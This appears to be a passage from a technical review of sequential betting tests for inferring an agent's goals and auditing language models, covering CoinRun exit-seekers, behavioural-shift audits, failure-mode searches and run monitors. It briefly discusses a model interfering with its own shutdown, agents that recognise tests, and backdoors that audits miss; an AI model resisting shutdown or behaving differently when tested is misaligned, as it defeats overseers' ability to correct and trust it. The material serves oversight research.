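$$E_t = \exp\!\Big\{\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{t} d_i \;-\; \psi(\lambda)\sum_{i=1}^{t}(d_i-\hat d_i)^2\Big\}, \qquad \psi(\lambda)=\frac{-\ln(1-c\lambda)-c\lambda}{c^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the first forecaster's penalty minus the second's on trial $i$, and $\hat d_i$ is a guess at it made beforehand. The constant $c$ is twice the largest possible difference, and the observer fixes λ between 0 and $1/c$ in advance. The first sum grows when the first forecaster does worse, and the second sum allows for chance variation. The differences must be bounded, but neither forecaster has to be right and the trials don't have to be independent.

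At the fork, the null becomes "the agent's chance of taking the exit, averaged over the trials so far, has never been above one half". A coin-seeker that takes the exit on every seventh trial satisfies this null but violates the stricter null, which applies the one-half limit to each trial separately. With the value of λ that Arnold and colleagues suggest, log-wealth grows by about 0.12 per trial for an ordinary exit-seeker. Ignoring overshoot, reaching £20 therefore takes about 25 trials, compared with 15.5 for the 1.6-to-0.4 bets and 3.6 when the observer knows β.

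In return, the observer gets a sound answer about which hypothesis forecasts better, but that hypothesis may not name the agent's goal. Consider again the coin-seeker that repeats its first choice forever. If it happens to take the exit first, "exit" is the better forecaster from then on. The observer could then correctly reject "coin" as a forecaster, but would be wrong to infer that the agent wants the exit.

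The choice of scoring rule can also change which goal is favoured. If one of the models is true, any proper scoring rule gives it the best expected score, by definition. If all the models are wrong, different proper rules may favour different models. For the coin-seeker that takes the exit 30% of the time, "coin" forecasts 5% and "exit" forecasts 60%. The logarithmic score favours "exit", which has a divergence of 0.18 compared with 0.32 for "coin". The Brier score favours "coin", because 0.05 is closer to 0.3 than 0.6 is.

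Arnold and colleagues extend the comparison to any number of models, starting with all of them in a set. For each model, they average the e-processes that compare it with each rival and adjust the average for the number of models. They remove a model from the set when its adjusted value reaches 1/α. With probability at least 1 − α, the set contains every best model at all times.

In the first simulation, 49 forecasters, exactly one of them ideal, predicted 1,000 values of a random process. With α at 10%, the set never excluded the ideal forecaster in 1,000 runs, and it still held 8.4 forecasters on average at the end. An older method built for a single look at the data generally gave smaller sets, but with repeated use it kept the best forecaster only about 80% of the time instead of the 90% it was designed for. The new sets are cautious, and an observer with many similar goals on the list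 should expect several to remain.

Another version allows the best model to change. Arnold and colleagues used it to compare forecasts of wind gusts, and some models that had left the set came back later. This would suit an observer of an agent that is still learning or that switches goals. This version always has at least one best model, however bad the whole list is. If the list contains only "coin" and "exit" and the agent always turns left, both models forecast equally badly, and the set will usually keep both. Adding a forecaster without a goal is a sensible precaution. It could, for example, predict each action from how often the agent has taken it in the same situation. If it eliminates every goal from the set, the list or the behaviour models need to be improved, though detecting a small error this way can take several hundred trials.

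### Goals that no behaviour can separate

Even if the behaviour model is exactly right and the data are unlimited, many reward functions may predict the same behaviour. They can differ by rewards that cancel out along any path, or by rewards for things that never happen. In CoinRun, for example, a reward for passing through the end wall makes no difference while the wall is solid. Skalse and Abate show that, for the standard behaviour models, this ambiguity is harmless as long as the observer uses the inferred reward in the same environment, but that the inferred reward is not guaranteed to carry over to a new one. This is a serious objection to testing goals by behaviour at all when the observer wants to predict what an agent will do after deployment.

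Rejections are unaffected when two goals predict the same behaviour, because evidence that rules out one also rules out the other. But accepting "coin" supports only the conclusion that the agent pursues "coin" or another goal that predicts the same behaviour.

Different trials can distinguish between goals in such a group. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao and colleagues showing that data from several environments reduce the ambiguity, and Langosco and colleagues used this approach when they made the wall permeable. Järviniemi and colleagues argue for the same strategy with language models. A model that interferes with its own shutdown may be trying to preserve itself, or it may be easy to manipulate into almost any behaviour. Comparing scenarios with and without a threat to the model helps to separate these explanations, because the threat should matter only if the model is trying to preserve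 itself.

This reply is limited because a finite set of trials always leaves some situations untried. If the agent can recognise a test, the untried situations include the ones that matter most. Santos-Grueiro concludes that behavioural tests can find failures and bound conduct within the tested conditions, but that verifying more would require evidence from inside the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, question how anyone could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it in under a certain number of minutes. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger. In a maze with no cheese, wandering at random fits the goal of getting cheese as well as any other behaviour does. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and only indicates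 how well a formal model fits a system.

A goal hypothesis in a sequential test is a claim about how well a goal fits the agent's behaviour, and whoever lists the hypotheses decides how finely to divide the goals. For example, "win" and "win quickly" can share one composite hypothesis until someone needs to tell them apart. A match that the player can win only slowly would then help. But once the observer has fixed the list and the behaviour models, the limit on false rejections is a theorem that does not depend on the observer.

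Their example of two mice is harder to answer because it concerns what the models leave out. Each mouse sees the other's moves, and a mouse that heads away from the cheese may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Similarly, a coin-seeker at the fork might sensibly take the exit if it sees a faster rival running for the coin. If the behaviour model omits the rival, that choice counts as evidence against "coin", and even a robust test would fail if the agent did this often enough.

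## Sequential tests run on language models and agents

Researchers who run sequential tests on language models usually compare the system with an earlier version of itself, a pass mark, or successful past runs, instead of modelling how an agent with a given goal would behave.

### Checking whether a certified model has changed

A regulator may certify a language model and later want to know whether the company behind it has altered its behaviour. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a betting test for an auditor who can send prompts but cannot inspect the model. A scoring function, such as a toxicity classifier, rates each reply from 0 to 1. The auditor sends the same prompt to the certified version and the current one, and gets scores $b$ and $b'$. The null is that the distributions of these scores differ by no more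 than a tolerance ε. Each prompt multiplies the bettor's money by

$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

Here φ is a small neural network that the auditor trains on earlier prompts to make the money grow. Its output stays between −1/2 and 1/2, so the money never reaches zero. The distance between the two distributions is the largest average value of $\phi(b)-\phi(b')$ that any such network could achieve. If the null is true, the numerator averages at most $1+\varepsilon$, which never exceeds $e^{\varepsilon}$. The bet is therefore fair or unfavourable, and the auditor can reject the null when the money reaches 1/α.

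If taking the exit at the fork scores 1 and taking the coin scores 0, a tolerance of 0.1 allows the exit rate to change by about ten percentage points. Suppose the certified agent took the exit 20% of the time and the new version takes it 80% of the time. With a tolerance of zero, the best bet needs about nine pairs of trials to reach £20. But the test will also eventually reject if the agent has only become better at seeking coins and now takes the exit 5% of the time.

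Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and saved ten checkpoints of each. With zero tolerance and α at 5%, the test had an almost 80% chance of detecting even the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original within 2,000 prompts. It needed fewer prompts for checkpoints that had changed more. When both sets of replies came from the same model, false alarms stayed below 5% in 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts.

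They also ran an ordinary two-sample test after every 25 prompts. It raised a false alarm in two of 24 runs for each of two models and in none for the third, while the betting test raised one false alarm across all three models. These counts are too small to show much. The ordinary test's false alarm rate was also well below the 37% that Armitage and colleagues calculated for 100 looks, perhaps because both replies answered the same prompt and so had more similar scores than the test assumes.

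The tolerance matters when a developer expects some change. Richter and colleagues trained Llama 3 on five unrelated groups of tasks, and its toxicity rose each time. The version trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes was the most toxic, and was worse than a model deliberately tuned to refuse less. The test detected all five versions with a tolerance of 0.0038, the distance they estimated between the original model and itself with different sampling settings.

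A translation audit used the change produced by adding worked examples to the prompt as its tolerance. The test distinguished Llama 3 from Aya 23, a general-purpose multilingual model, in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. With larger versions of both models, it detected no difference above the tolerance in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. This seems correct, since adding examples improved the larger Llama model's translation scores almost as much as switching to the larger Aya model did.

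Choosing ε this way has a weakness, because the estimated distance depends on what the network has learned. For some checkpoints, the estimate was still rising when Richter and colleagues had used every prompt in the collection. An auditor who sets the tolerance from a small sample may therefore set it too low, and a long audit may reject a change that the auditor meant to allow. The test can also miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. It also needs a scoring function, and hardly any exist for deception.

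An auditor who has a copy of the advertised model can test the narrower null that the service is running that model. Under this null, the copy and the service behave alike on every prompt, so the auditor can choose each prompt based on earlier replies. In *Betting against the simulator* (2026), the auditor did this for a small Qwen model whose provider might have substituted a cheaper version. The three methods that learned their bets during the audit detected the substitution in every run, after 78 to 130 queries. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compares a betting test with Wald's test on 2,000 simulated streams of up to 200 queries. With α at 5%, the betting test wrongly flagged services running the advertised model 0.45% of the time, and Wald's test did so 2.35% of the time. When the substitute differed only in a sampling setting, the betting test almost never stopped, and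 the paper treats such an audit as indeterminate.

### Searching for weak spots

A system can behave exactly as it did when it was certified and still have an undiscovered fault. An auditor looking for faults will naturally ask more of the kinds of questions that have caused trouble so far. This makes the results a poor guide to average performance, so Zhou and colleagues test two other claims. They call a group of inputs a failure mode if it makes up at least a set share of all inputs (5% in their experiments) and the system's average score on it is below a pass mark.

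The null hypothesis is that the model has no failure mode. If this is true, the model correctly answers questions drawn at random from any large enough group at least as often as the pass mark requires, so the auditor can bet on errors in any such group. If the pass mark is 85% and the auditor bets on an accuracy of 50%, each error multiplies the auditor's money by 3.3 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.59. Three errors in a row are enough to reject the null.

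The auditor can improve the bet by estimating the error rate from earlier answers. Finding a group that the system handles badly may take time, so the auditor can also divide the initial £1 among accounts that start betting at different points. This limits the damage from early losses on groups that the system handles well.

The auditor's null is that their search will succeed, meaning that from some point within a budget of $m$ observations, every group they choose will be below the pass mark. Rejecting this null means the system has passed the audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reject it before observation $m$ with probability above α, because until then a search that is about to succeed may look exactly like one that never will. The bets against this null therefore start at observation $m$. If no failure mode exists, no search can find one, so the two nulls cannot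 both be true and each test can use the full α.

How informative a passed audit is depends on how well the auditor searches for failures. In CoinRun, an auditor who tried only levels with the coin at the right-hand end would pass an agent that ignores coins. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing becomes equivalent to having no failure mode as the budget grows, provided the search is sure to settle on groups below the pass mark whenever any exist. Some search methods meet this condition with unlimited data, but that does not establish whether 40 observations are enough.

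The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated right and wrong answers. The simulated system was at least 85% accurate in biology and physics, and in three of its four versions it was weaker in chemistry. Each audit could use up to 250 observations, with $m$ set at 40. The adaptive auditor trained a small network to predict where errors would occur. It found the weakness much more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans, which frequently passed the faulty system. Those passes accurately described what the auditors' own searches had found, but a reader could easily mistake them for proof that the system was safe.

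The fastest audits took 15 to 25 observations, but in these the auditor already knew which group was weak. This speed is plausible, since the best bet against an accuracy of 85% needs about 20 observations when the true accuracy is 62.5%. By the same calculation, passing a good system takes longer, about 76 observations after the first 40 if its accuracy is 94%.

A second experiment tested a real language-model pipeline that extracted social information from 81 clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With a pass mark of 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to focus on the weak categories without access to the category scores.

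These results apply only to the inputs the auditor samples from. If the auditor writes new questions instead of sampling real ones, a failure may belong to a group of inputs that makes up much less than 5% of real use.

### Stopping runs that look likely to fail

Sadhuka and colleagues test each run separately. As an agent works through a task, a second model, the verifier, scores its progress after each step. The null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer, so a false rejection means raising an alarm about a run that would have succeeded.

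The best statistic would be the probability of the scores so far among failing runs divided by their probability among successful ones. Nobody knows these probabilities, so their method, E-valuator, learns the ratio from past runs with known outcomes. For each step $t$, it trains a classifier that estimates the chance of success, $\hat g_t$, from the scores so far. If a share $\hat\pi$ of past runs succeeded, Bayes' rule turns this estimate into a ratio:

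$$\hat M_t=\frac{1-\hat g_t}{\hat g_t}\cdot\frac{\hat\pi}{1-\hat\pi}$$

A threshold of 1/α would be safe only if this ratio were exact, so E-valuator sets its threshold from data instead.

1. Set aside some runs that played no part in training the classifiers, and keep only the successful ones.
2. Record the highest value that $\hat M_t$ reached in each run.
3. Sort these peaks, and choose one so high that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than a share α of all successful runs would go above it.
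4. Flag a new run as soon as its ratio exceeds this threshold.

Here δ is the chance that the calibration sample was misleading, not a missed-rejection rate. The false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on $\hat M_t$ being a likelihood ratio. If a new successful run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its peak is another draw from the distribution of calibration peaks, however badly the classifiers perform. Poor classifiers therefore don't increase false alarms, though they do make the method miss failing runs.

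The calibration set must contain at least $\ln\delta/\ln(1-\alpha)$ successful runs. Sadhuka and colleagues divide a total false-alarm limit of 5% into α = 4.5% and δ = 0.5%, which requires at least 116 runs. With 200 runs, the threshold is the second-highest peak among them, and a new successful run exceeds it only about 1% of the time on average. With a small calibration set, the method therefore raises far fewer false alarms than its limit allows.

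The limit on false alarms also holds only if new runs resemble the old ones. Suppose a tenth of successful runs involve hard tasks on which the agent struggles at first. A monitor could flag half of these runs and no other successful runs, and still meet a 5% limit. If users then sent only hard tasks, the monitor would falsely flag half of the successful runs.

The experiments covered six sets of mathematical and general-knowledge questions and three agents: two that used tools and a Claude model that reasoned in steps. E-valuator's false-alarm rate stayed within its limit on all six question sets. The HotpotQA results with a 40% limit were as follows.

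| Method | False alarms | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, no calibration | 60% | 84% |
| Learned ratio, threshold based on 1/α | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The threshold based on 1/α barely exceeded the limit here, but it also exceeded its limit on three of the other sets.

On the MATH problems, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy and used 84% of the tokens by stopping early. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have done almost as well. On another set, E-valuator kept up to 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

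In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) question whether the learned ratio is needed. They calibrated a single threshold on the verifier's latest score and tested it on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations. It caught about as many incorrect solutions as E-valuator and flagged them earlier, after about half of the steps. On harmful content, each method did better on one of the two data sets. An "anytime" version of E-valuator exceeded its 5% and 10% limits for one model.

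This contradicts the bottom row of the table, where calibrating the raw score worked badly. The difference probably comes from the verifiers. Sadhuka and colleagues used fairly weak ones, so the history of scores may have contained useful information that the latest score lacked. Schirmer and colleagues had a stronger verifier for mathematics, so the history had less to add.

A monitor can also work without a verifier. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) learns readable rules from past runs, built from conditions such as "the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails", and bets on how often these rules fire. On software-repair tasks, its monitor saved 34% of tokens and raised the share of correct results from 18.3% of all runs to 21.6% of the runs it let finish. It stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded and, these figures imply, about 30% of those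 that would have failed. Like E-valuator, it assumes that future successful runs resemble past ones.

### From outcomes to goals

The three main methods support different conclusions, and their error limits come from different places.

| Test | What a rejection supports | What the error limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Richter and colleagues | Scores on these prompts have changed by more than ε | The definition of distance and randomly drawn prompts |
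| Zhou and colleagues, model's null | Some sizeable group scores below the pass mark | Random draws from each chosen group |
| Zhou and colleagues, auditor's null | This search does not keep finding weak groups | The budget and random draws |
| Sadhuka and colleagues | This run looks unlike most successful runs | Calibration runs that resemble new ones |

None of these methods shows which goal an agent pursues. Suppose an auditor applied all three to the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level. The first could show that a newly trained version collected fewer coins than the old one. The second could show that the agent did badly when the coin was away from the end wall, and the third could flag a level in which it was about to miss the coin. An agent that wanted the coin but was bad at reaching it could produce the same results. DISCO also tests behaviours. *The Alignment Auditor*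 infers a reward but has no stopping rule with an error limit.

*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to testing what agents want. It takes the players' payoffs as known and tests whether their play fits an equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy. The bettor wins money when another action would have given a player a higher payoff. This is not yet a test of a goal, because it can reject an agent that pursues the goal imperfectly. Suppose that at the fork the coin has a payoff of 1 and the exit 0, and that the bettor stakes a fifth of the wealth each time on the claim that always taking the coin would give a higher payoff. Each exit choice multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and a coin choice leaves it unchanged. The wealth passes £20 at the 17th exit, which a coin-seeker with β = ln 4 reaches after about 85 trials. The test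 correctly rejects the claim that the agent plays perfectly for coins, even though the agent still wants them.

A test of a goal therefore needs a behaviour model that allows for mistakes. It also needs at least one rival goal, and trials in which the goals predict different actions. Without a rival, as in Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test of a single policy, a rejection may only mean that the behaviour model is wrong.

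The behaviour model is the hardest of these to justify. Sadhuka and colleagues calibrated their threshold on labelled runs, where an answer key shows whether the answer was correct. An observer cannot simply do the same, because no such key shows what goal an agent was pursuing. The observer could calibrate on agents trained to seek the coin, and the guarantee would then cover new agents from the same training process. But the agent under suspicion usually comes from a different process, such as training in which the coin never moved. Calibration can expose a bad behaviour model, but limiting the error rate for the suspect agent still requires a null hypothesis broad enough to include that agent.

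### A protocol for testing a goal

The following protocol combines methods from several fields and is not a published procedure. The numbers come from worked examples for the fork, which assume α = 5% and an exit-seeker with competence β = ln 4.

1. Write each goal as a claim about behaviour in stated conditions. Include a rival that involves no goal, such as the habit of always turning left, and merge any goals whose differences would not affect a decision.
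2. Work out what each goal predicts in every kind of trial available, and choose kinds that separate each pair. If no available trial separates two goals, treat them as one hypothesis.
3. Decide which coin-seekers the null must cover. A cautious choice is every agent that takes the coin at least half the time on each trial, whatever has happened before. Clear the agent's memory and change the random seed between trials, so that one choice does not determine the next.
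4. Check that the agent is not perversely bad at getting what it wants. Put the coin and the exit together in one arm, and bet against the claim that the agent takes that arm at most half the time. Reaching £20 takes about 17 trials. The check assumes that an agent that does better than chance here also does so at the fork. Proving that the agent takes the full arm more than 70% of the time would take about 120 trials and save only about ten later, so it is rarely worth the effort for a single test.
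5. Fix α, the bets, the largest number of trials and the verdict if they run out. Then rehearse the whole procedure on agents trained to seek the coin. If none of 59 such agents leads to a false rejection, the observer can be 95% confident that the rate for agents trained in this way is below 5%.
6. Start again with new trials and a new £1. Earlier results may guide the choice of each trial, but fix the set-up before the agent moves. Keep every run in the record, including any that go badly for the bettor.
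7. Keep a separate e-process against each goal, and reject the goal if its e-process reaches £20. With the 1.6-to-0.4 bets, rejecting "coin" takes about 17 trials. Step 4 and this step can each use the full 5%, because a coin-seeker is either competent or perverse. A false verdict on a competent one requires an error in this step, and a false verdict on a perverse one requires an error in step 4. When testing a batch of agents, apply e-BH to the e-values for "coin".
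8. Check how well the surviving goals predict choices in a kind of trial not used so far, and compare them with a forecaster that knows only how often the agent has taken each action. If the forecaster does clearly better, revise the list or the behaviour models and return to step 1. Otherwise, report which goals the test rejected and which survived, along with the kinds of trial and the range of competence that the null covered.
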